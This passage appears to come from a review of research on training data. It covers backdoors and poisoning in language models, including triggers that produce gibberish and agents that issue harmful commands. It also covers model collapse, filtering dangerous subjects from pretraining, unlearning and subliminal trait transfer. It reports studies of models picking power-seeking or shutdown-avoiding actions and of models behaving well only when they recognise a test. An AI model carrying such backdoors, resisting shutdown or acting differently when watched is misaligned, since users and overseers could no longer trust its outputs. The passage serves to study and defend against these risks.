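Poisoning failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The team measured the effect by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, and an increase of 50 means noticeably worse text. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

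The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data (about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens) and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, at the usual 20 tokens per weight. The poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model, but the effect was about the same. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. In fine-tuning, too, a similar number of poisoned examples was enough whether the model saw 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

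This helps settle the earlier question of whether poisoning requires a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of examples. The share matters in Hardt and colleagues' theorem because ordinary examples that carry the same marker counteract the poisoned ones. If a trigger never occurs in ordinary text, no clean examples counteract it, however large the corpus. The model must still fit its data closely enough to learn from so few examples, which these models did with 250 documents but not with 100.

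A model with this backdoor writes normal text unless someone enters the trigger. The trigger makes the model produce gibberish in that conversation but doesn't change its weights, so the next user still gets a normal answer. The poison therefore degrades a tiny fraction of the model's output and doesn't disable the model.

The damage stays narrow because the model can use the trigger to distinguish the poisoned examples from the rest of its training data. Random noise does little harm for much the same reason. False text without a trigger has no such marker, so it could affect ordinary answers.

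### What survives later training

A backdoor matters in practice only if it survives fine-tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models to be helpful and safe.

Three of the four effects the researchers tried to plant were still measurable afterwards. One trigger could make a model produce gibberish, another could make it repeat its private instructions, and the third effect biased its comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. The fourth effect, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive. The gibberish effect persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. These models were trained on only about 5% as much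 data as a full training run of first-generation Olmo, which may have affected what they could learn.

The biased comparisons needed no trigger, so they affected anyone who asked about those subjects. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to plausible falsehood. The poison made up about 100 million tokens and covered only about 100 comparisons, or roughly a million tokens per comparison. That is more than the 420,000 tokens Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, but the 2024 team didn't look for the smallest amount that would work, so the requirement may be much lower.

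Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The rate depended on how they had distributed the poisoned data during training, but they had too few cases to say why. They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning.

More recent work found stronger persistence, this time in agents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, again with up to 0.1% poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. They tested two kinds of trigger, counting a prompt as a success for the attacker if the agent issued a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts:

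| Weights in the agent | Success with the stronger trigger | Success with the weaker trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ability. Ordinary testing would therefore miss the problem. Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison in the largest model, using the weaker trigger. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the success rate was 1.4% in a single training run. This result is much weaker than the gibberish result, so a small fixed number of documents may not be enough for every behaviour.

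A poisoned agent is thus as capable as a clean one, and more dangerous. An overseer might still want a harmless version of this effect, such as a secret phrase that makes a model produce only gibberish. Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest that publishers could put such a phrase on their pages, so that a model that retrieves those pages can't produce anything meaningful. But the phrase would affect only conversations in which it appeared, and anyone who discovered it could filter it out or misuse it. A developer willing to install such a phrase could also switch the model off.

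### Models trained on other models' output

Developers can also damage their own data by training new models on text that earlier models wrote. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it typically appears within a few generations if each is trained on too little fresh human data.

When models train on the output of earlier models, rare facts and unusual wording disappear first. Suppose a phrase appears in one of 10,000 human-written passages, and a model learns exactly that frequency. If the model then writes 10,000 passages, there is a 37% chance that none will contain the phrase. A second model trained only on those passages can't learn the phrase, and neither can any later model in the chain. Common material survives, so the output becomes more uniform with each model.

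Keeping the original passages prevents this, since the phrase always remains in at least one of them. It also limits the build-up of errors. Take a very simple "model" that only estimates an average from a fixed number of measurements, then generates the same number of new ones around its estimate for the next model to use. If each batch replaces the last, every model adds a new error of the same size to those before it. If each batch joins the earlier ones, the new error counts for less each time, because the pool is larger. In the table, the error is the average squared error compared with that of the first model:

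| Model in the chain | Error if new data replace old | Error if new data join old | Chance the phrase is gone if new data replace old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.25 | 37% |
| 5th | 5 | 1.46 | 69% |
| 10th | 10 | 1.55 | 83% |
| 100th | 100 | 1.63 | 98% |

When the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64, however long the chain gets. Language models are far more complicated than an average, but theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for data that follow a bell curve, replacing all the real data with model output forces collapse, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which error stayed bounded when model output accumulated alongside real data. It also warns that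 repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own output can reduce its range of less common skills.

*Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys earlier research, describes a proof that seems to contradict this. It shows that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. The disagreement may come partly from how researchers define collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions vary, and counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model that has stopped improving could meet that definition and still be usable.

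Developers can't always control the mixture of human and synthetic text. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the proposed remedies assume a developer who runs the training loop, knows which model produced the text, or has labels to check it against. Someone who collects unlabelled web pages may have none of these advantages. Even so, if machine-written text flooded the web, developers could keep training on the human text they have already stored, which is the standard advice in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Synthetic text could make reliable material about recent events harder to find, but a model without that material would still work, with out-of-date knowledge.

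### Scale, private pipelines and plausible falsehood

The largest model in the 250-document study took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Mohri and colleagues put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^26, some 25,000 times as many. Extrapolating that far is hard because the trends with model size differ. Larger models tolerated junk data better, but training on noisy data became less stable and agent backdoors became more effective. The number of documents needed for a gibberish backdoor hardly changed. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but testing that would take far more computing power than they had.

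Commercial developers keep their data pipelines private. In the poisoning experiments, researchers put the documents straight into the corpus, whereas an outsider's documents would first have to get past a company's filters. Filters may well catch gibberish, but fluent documents are harder to spot. Many developers, including the Olmo team, also add an intermediate training stage, and Hu and colleagues say nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive it.

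The largest gap in these experiments is that none tested large amounts of plausible false text across major subjects. If a model's answer does work roughly like a vote among similar examples, a handful of false documents might be enough to change an obscure fact, while a well-known fact is safe unless the false versions rival thousands of true ones. A saboteur could then make a model unreliable on many minor subjects without affecting its grammar, arithmetic or general knowledge. Disabling the model would require about as much convincing false text as there is true text, on one major subject after another. Whether campaigns such as Poison Fountain, which tries to get poisoned text into AI training data, could produce anything like this depends on what reaches developers from the open web.

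## Experiments that leave dangerous subjects out of training

To keep a model from learning a dangerous ability, a developer can leave the relevant text out of its training data and otherwise train as usual. Researchers have tested this on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Some filtered models did no better than guessing on questions about the missing subject, but did about as well as unfiltered models on most other questions. Restoring the knowledge took much more training than undoing a safeguard added to a finished model. However, a filtered model can still use a dangerous document that someone gives it. Filtering has also been less successful at changing how models behave than at limiting what they know.

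### How developers build and test a filter

The developer first has to define the subject to leave out. Removing all of biology would also remove medicine and farming, while removing only material about weapons would leave in most of the ordinary science that a weapon-maker needs.

The developer then labels which documents are about the dangerous subject. The simplest method is to search for words from a list of telltale terms. A more careful method is to train a classifier on examples that people or a larger model have already sorted. The classifier scores how likely each document, or in some cases each token, is to be about the subject.

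The developer then chooses a threshold and removes everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more of the subject but also removes more good text. Recall is the share of the unwanted material that the filter catches, and precision is the share of the removed material that was unwanted. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) criticises one published filter that had 98% recall but only 44% precision, and removed more than 8% of the training data. In a corpus of 100 million documents, it would remove about 8 million. Of those, about 3.5 million would be on the subject and 4.5 million would not. Roughly 72,000 documents on the subject would stay in the corpus.

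The 72,000 documents that slip through could matter, since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250. But all 250 trained the model to give the same simple response, whereas a science consists of many separate facts, each of which may appear in only a few of the 72,000.

Finally, the developer trains one model on the filtered corpus and another on the full one, then compares them on the removed subject, neighbouring subjects and unrelated ones. The neighbouring subjects matter most for judging unintended harm to the model's knowledge, since a filter aimed at virology is more likely to weaken its knowledge of general biology than of French history.

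### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reports a large public test of this kind. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The removed subject was biology related to biological weapons. They tested the models' knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be close to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves.

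The team had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by EleutherAI, which led the project, puts the resulting list at about 6,000 terms. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, 91.58% of the pretraining documents, stayed in the corpus without further checks. A small classifier could then identify which of the rest were really about the subject. Searching for words takes so little computing that the whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

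The "strong" filter removed every document the word list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used higher-quality text. The "weak" filter was the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to keep the amount of training equal.

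A model can do well on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also made a harder test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder test. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, they did better than chance but much worse than the unfiltered model. The team saw no overall loss on subjects outside biology.

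O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal processing. Before anyone tampered with the models, the two methods performed similarly. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the harder test.

The difference appeared when the team tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about the subject (about 305 million tokens), more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, wore off even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might do innocently, while the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject stayed the same. The filtered models probably held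 up better because safeguards added to a finished model tend to hide knowledge without removing it, so a little more training brings it back, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the resistance is modest in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the model's training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such fine-tuning run at about $50. Finding the text may be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, according to their makers, and O'Brien and colleagues expect genuinely dangerous material to be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. They add that nobody has worked out how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the damage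 it can do. The protection therefore depends on how much good text about the subject is already in circulation, which the model's developer doesn't control.

The team also had a language model rewrite the scientific documents with false information, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and mixed the rewritten documents into the final stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the topic to guess better. They also think that rewriting documents one at a time failed to produce a consistent set of false beliefs. This is only one attempt, but it suggests that leaving a subject out may be easier than replacing it with plausible falsehoods.

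### When the missing knowledge is in front of the model

Filtering training data affects what a model can recall much more than what it can understand from text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the context window, because they had learned enough general reading ability from the rest of the corpus.

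Circuit breaking partly offset this weakness because it interferes with the model's processing of such text, whatever its source. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even when given the abstract. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstract.

How serious this weakness is depends on whether the dangerous information is public. If a search engine can find it, the user could have read it without the model's help, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. The model may still save an inexperienced reader time or explain the difficult parts. If the information isn't public, the model can't look it up. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from the weakness by training one filtered model and connecting it to a restricted library only for users it trusts.

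### Filtering by the token

Dangerous passages often sit in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that works on whole documents must either discard harmless text or keep dangerous text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. These models were too small to show truly dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology.

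One way to remove a token is to let the model read it but not train the model to predict it, which keeps the surrounding sentence readable. The training software can also replace the token with a blank marker, which gives the model less chance to pick up medicine from context.

Rathi and Radford labelled the tokens with a tool that splits an existing language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They selected 600 features related to medicine and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Because this method takes too much compute to run on a whole corpus, they used its labels to train a small classifier. They then varied the classifier's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering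 consistently reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. Some of the models' free-form answers to patients' questions were fluent but wrong, and others repeated the same word over and over.

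Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a slowdown in training. They estimate how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token filtering and about 30-fold with document filtering.

Their model with 1.8 billion weights would have read about 36 billion tokens, at the usual 20 tokens per weight. With six operations per weight per token, that gives:

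6 × 1.8 billion × 36 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10^20 operations

3.9 × 10^20 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 5.6 × 10^16 operations

At the same ratio of tokens to weights, the smaller amount of computing would train a model with about 22 million weights:

| Filtering of the 1.8-billion-weight model | Slowdown on medical text | Unfiltered model with the same loss | Text that model would read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.8 billion weights | 36 billion tokens |
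| Whole documents | About 30 times | About 330 million weights | 6.6 billion tokens |
| Single tokens | Over 7,000 times | About 22 million weights | 430 million tokens |

In medicine, the token-filtered model is about as good as a model one-eightieth of its size, while in other subjects it performs almost like a normal model with 1.8 billion weights. The exact fraction is somewhat uncertain. A model that small would have about 22 million weights, fewer than any model in the main experiment, so the estimate appears to extend the trend line beyond its last point.

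Someone who has the weights and a supply of medical text can undo the filter by fine-tuning the model on that text. This takes far less than 7,000 times the original training, so the 7,000 figure doesn't measure the effort involved. Rathi and Radford also measured this kind of recovery, and compared filtering with an unlearning method called RMU. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model, far less than the tenfold gap in *Deep Ignorance*. The two teams used different subjects, unlearning methods and definitions of recovery. Model size may also have contributed to the difference, because Rathi and Radford found that the advantage of filtering over RMU grew with the model.

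### Refusals and bad labels

A model that knows nothing about a subject might be bad at recognising it, and so fail to refuse questions about it. Researchers who filtered out toxic language had this problem. Rathi and Radford therefore trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The models trained on text with blanked-out tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and were no more likely to refuse ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

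Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to separate words it has learned to predict from words it hasn't. It is worse at telling one medical field from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train it to refuse the whole subject, but would find it hard to set different rules for the fields within it.

Labelling errors are a more serious problem. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. They compensate by lowering the threshold until almost nothing about medicine gets through, accepting that some good text is lost too. Larger models were less affected by this loss because they could learn the remaining subjects from less text, but the most aggressive filters still lowered performance overall.

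*Beyond Data Filtering* instead proposes training the model on all the data but steering the dangerous knowledge into a chosen group of weights, which the developer then deletes. Knowledge from unlabelled dangerous examples tends to end up in the same weights, and this type of method has worked when the labels caught only half of the harmful material. It also leaves the developer with two models, one with the dangerous knowledge and one without.

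Nobody knows whether these results hold for the largest commercial models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its context. They think filtering would still help in that case, because a model that has to work out a dangerous answer step by step produces more text for the company's monitoring software to catch than one that recalls it.

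### What developers disclose

*Beyond Data Filtering* reports that leading developers increasingly filter their pretraining data for safety, citing sources that include OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google's Gemma team. O'Brien and colleagues looked at such statements in 2025 and found none that precisely explained what the developer had removed, how much, or how anyone had checked the result.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment at Anthropic. The researchers used a classifier to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. Filtering reduced accuracy above chance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% and preserved useful abilities. On a test with four options, for example, a score of 55% would fall to about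 45%, because the 30 points above chance would shrink to 20. O'Brien described the results in a forum post as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. Both experiments found that filtering reduced harmful knowledge, but a cut of one-third is much less than a fall to chance. The two teams used different tests, so the difference is weak evidence of which filter was better.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in the documentation for the open-weight model it released in 2025 that it had filtered harmful content, especially dangerous knowledge about biology, out of the pretraining data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies could easily do this kind of research but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright.

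Not every developer's filter covers weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that removes duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves detection "for individual harms" to future versions. When a company says it "filters its data for safety", it may therefore mean anything from deleting phone numbers to removing a branch of virology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities, but expensive and error-prone at full scale, where it can also lower data quality.

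### Biological models without viral data

Specialised biological models learn from protein or genome sequences much as language models learn from text. Their developers can define the subject to remove more precisely than language model developers can, because public databases label each sequence with the organism it came from. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Both models did worse on tasks involving the missing viruses.

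Neither project fully showed how strong the effect was or how it changed with model size. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They tested how well the models could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict how mutations affect it, and identify which distant parts of it touch when it folds. Filtering out viral proteins made the larger models worse at all three tasks on viral proteins. On other proteins, filtering hardly changed performance on the first two tasks and made the largest model slightly better at the third.

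This result is an average, and the effect of filtering varied a good deal between virus families. In predictions about mutations, filtering clearly hurt the model with 3 billion weights on only one family, which was also the one that the unfiltered models filled in best. Filtering made almost no difference in some other families, possibly because the unfiltered models were already poor at them. Each version was also trained only once, and the tests measure predictions about viral proteins rather than anyone's ability to cause harm.

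These results bear on Bostrom's argument that a capable system could infer what people withhold from it. Between the smallest and the largest size, the unfiltered models improved by 0.196 at predicting viral mutations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The filtered models improved by 0.071, about 36% as much. Their training data contained nothing labelled as viral, so that improvement came from other proteins, some of them close relatives of viral ones. The models can therefore infer some of what was withheld, but the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Rathi and Radford saw the same pattern in medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues cite another team that found it in language models with up to 5 billion weights.

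So far, filtering has become more effective as models grow, the opposite of what Bostrom's argument would suggest. But all these models are small, and none could reason about a problem at length, as the systems he was concerned about can.

Fine-tuning a biological model on the proteins withheld from its training restored almost all of the lost performance. Filtering such a model's training data is therefore weak protection once the weights are public, unless the withheld data are also hard to get.

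### Controlling access to the data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, graded by how much a dataset is likely to add to a model's dangerous abilities. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers basic data about viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Level 2 covers data that connect a virus's makeup to what it does in animals, and Level 3 covers the same kind of data for people. Level 4 covers data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones.

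Researchers using the most sensitive levels of data would send their code to a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous material would also have to stay inside. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest planting decoys, such as a protein that could never fold, to reveal when someone opens a file without good reason. Restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives.

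The plan applies mainly to data that scientists have yet to produce. Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the data relevant to protein models is already public, and a new rule can't recall it. The plan also assumes that a model needs a certain kind of data to gain the matching ability. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the levels if models could get the same results from plain sequences, and they mention models that already predict viral fitness from such sequences. The protein experiments partly support the assumption. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, performance fell mostly on those families, which suggests that data on one family is a poor substitute for data on another.

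Two other proposals fit the same approach. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends removing one class of material from pretraining and opening another to verified scientists whose institutions supervise them. It lists as limitations that people share passwords, impostors may get through, and identity checks don't reveal intentions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, treats graded data as one of several layers of protection, alongside tests before release, limits on publishing weights, and monitoring during use.

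### Text about misbehaving AI

Developers might also use filtering to change how a model behaves. The web has many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off, and a language model learns from them what an "AI assistant" is likely to do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether training on such text makes models behave worse. They used models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and the same unfiltered model as their baseline.

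One new model was trained on a corpus without most of its discussion of AI. A word list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents, including science fiction about evil machines. Two other models were trained on the full corpus plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of their training text. One model's artificial documents described AI systems that misbehave in high-stakes situations, while the other's described systems that consider misbehaving and decide against it.

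The team then put the models through thousands of short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one unacceptable action that would help the AI gain power or avoid shutdown. The artificial documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios, but not in the rest:

| Training text | Unacceptable choices, situations covered by the artificial documents | Unacceptable choices, other situations |
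|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The benefit carried over to situations that the added documents didn't cover, while the harm from the bad examples did not. The ordinary model's 45% is near the 50% expected from choosing randomly between two options, so it is closer to indifference than to a settled preference for misbehaviour. The good examples may have worked so well partly because the model had no firm tendency to misbehave.

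The effect persisted after the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the examples late worked nearly as well. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of basic training, the fine-tuned model chose badly 15.2% of the time without the instruction, against 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. Adding the examples lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

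After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI did better than the ordinary model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bad examples simply make bad models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Other teams had found that models trained on some toxic text can be easier to make polite.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a way to reconcile this with their own success. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, comes from a few documents, so a model trained without those documents lacks it. A tendency such as rudeness or deception doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model can pick it up from almost any account of human behaviour. The model may also need examples of bad conduct to learn what to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems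 to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

Information about how people test and monitor AI systems is a borderline case. A model that has read about a test may recognise it and behave well only during the test. O'Brien wrote in the same forum post that he was studying how much of this material popular datasets contain, and that he hoped to train models without it. Because the material is factual knowledge, filtering should work better on it than on stories about evil robots, although an agent that can search the web might look it up.

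All of this evidence comes from single questions with two possible answers, and from one training run per model. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for realistic tests, in which an AI carries out a long task with tools and has time to do damage.

### Traits that pass through a filter

A filter that looks at content can only remove what is visible in the text. In an effect called subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats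 more often than it did before when asked for its favorite animal.

The numbers aren't quite random, because the instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher tends to produce, though nobody reading the lists would notice. A student built from the same original model can end up with the same preference for cats as it learns to imitate those digits.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. One of their student models originally chose wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it chose them in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standard introduction as the training examples, 19.9% with a different introduction, and 12.9% with none. The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect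 was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the team fine-tuned all the weights.

Other researchers disagree that the effect requires LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that traits also passed between models when training could change all the weights. Most of its detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million weights, and its strongest results for transfer between different models often came after training so long that the students' general language ability began to suffer. The effect may therefore occur without LoRA, but it is unclear how strong it would be in a large model under normal training.

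Traits can also pass from teacher to student through data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found this in eight new kinds of task, even after removing visible references to the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the student trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference. A stricter content filter would not have helped, since the trait lay in the choice of words rather than the meaning.

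Subliminal learning seems to be limited most by how closely the models are related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass three animal preferences between the unrelated model families Olmo and Qwen and found no transfer in either direction. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original effect but found that one model, Ministral, didn't show it at all. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different designs. In its own experiments, each model in a chain was trained on the output of the one before, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly.

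Most of these traits are harmless preferences, such as a liking for wolves, which are easy to measure. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted more general misbehaviour, so the risk isn't limited to them. But transmitting a preference is poor evidence that a detailed body of knowledge, such as virology, could be transmitted the same way. The effect is therefore a bigger problem for developers who filter training data to prevent bad behaviour than for those who filter it to remove a scientific subject.

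The risk is greatest when developers train a new model on the output of an older model from the same family, which is common practice. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each piece of text and testing that model for bad traits before using its output. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* offers a method that, in its own experiments, found and blocked the hidden traits without making the student worse at its task. Most of the evidence so far suggests that using a teacher from an unrelated family is also safer.

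## Experiments that erase or damage a trained model

Filtering only works before training, and many developers who want to remove something from a model already have the model. Retraining it on a cleaner corpus could cost as much as the original training. Researchers have therefore tried to remove single subjects from the weights of trained models, but most of their methods, like circuit breaking, only hide the knowledge. Researchers who study hardware faults have measured how much damage to its weights a model can take and still work. Changing a single bit sometimes ruins a model, but anyone with a clean copy can repair it in minutes.

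### Why a fact has no address

A model has no index of where each thing it learned is stored, unlike a disk, whose index lets a computer find a file and overwrite it. Each training step slightly changes many weights, and each weight helps to answer many questions.

Suppose a model has only two weights, 2 and 1. Each question is a pair of numbers, and the model answers by multiplying each number by the matching weight and adding the results:

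| Question | Answer with weights 2 and 1 | Answer with weights 2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| B: (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| C: (2, 1) | 5 | 2 |

To erase A by making its answer 0, while keeping B, a developer has to change the weights to 2 and −2, which makes C's answer wrong. No pair of weights can keep both B and C and lose A, because A's answer is always C's minus B's. Real models have billions of weights, which leaves much more room to change one answer without changing others. But they also hold far more facts, and many of them imply one another. Bostrom saw the same problem with withholding information.

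### Unlearning after training

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) review the field in *SoK* and define the ideal result of unlearning as the model a developer would get by retraining without the unwanted data. They distinguish between methods that aim to remove knowledge and methods that aim to suppress it. After suppression, a model may still hold the knowledge but behaves as if it didn't.

Gradient ascent, the simplest removal method, runs training backwards. The software adjusts the weights to make the unwanted text less likely, which raises the model's loss on it. The trouble is that the loss has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of a dangerous word from one in a thousand to one in a million makes little practical difference, but it adds 6.9 to the loss, so the software keeps changing weights long after the change has stopped being useful. According to Ren and colleagues, this can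 badly damage the model's general ability. Developers usually add ordinary text that the model must keep predicting well, and minimise a combined score:

total = forgetting term + λ × retaining term

Here λ sets how much the ordinary text counts. A later variant, negative preference optimization, also slows the backward training down.

Other methods disturb the model's internal activity. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model so that unwanted text pushes the activity in some of its layers in a random direction, while ordinary text produces roughly the same activity as before. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression and add that many methods meant to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it.

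### The relearning test

A model that fails every question on a subject may have lost the knowledge or may just not be producing it. To distinguish these cases, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, count a fact as removed only if the weights no longer depend on which answer was true. For example, if a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be the same as if the founding year had been 1949, apart from randomness in training.

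Nobody can check directly whether unlearned facts are still in a model's weights, so Deeb and Roger tested this by retraining. They divided a set of facts into five groups of 157, made the model unlearn all of them, then retrained it on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. The facts had to be independent, such as the dates of unrelated twentieth-century events, so that learning some would not help the model guess the others. If the model can answer questions about the fifth group again, the retraining can't have taught it those answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

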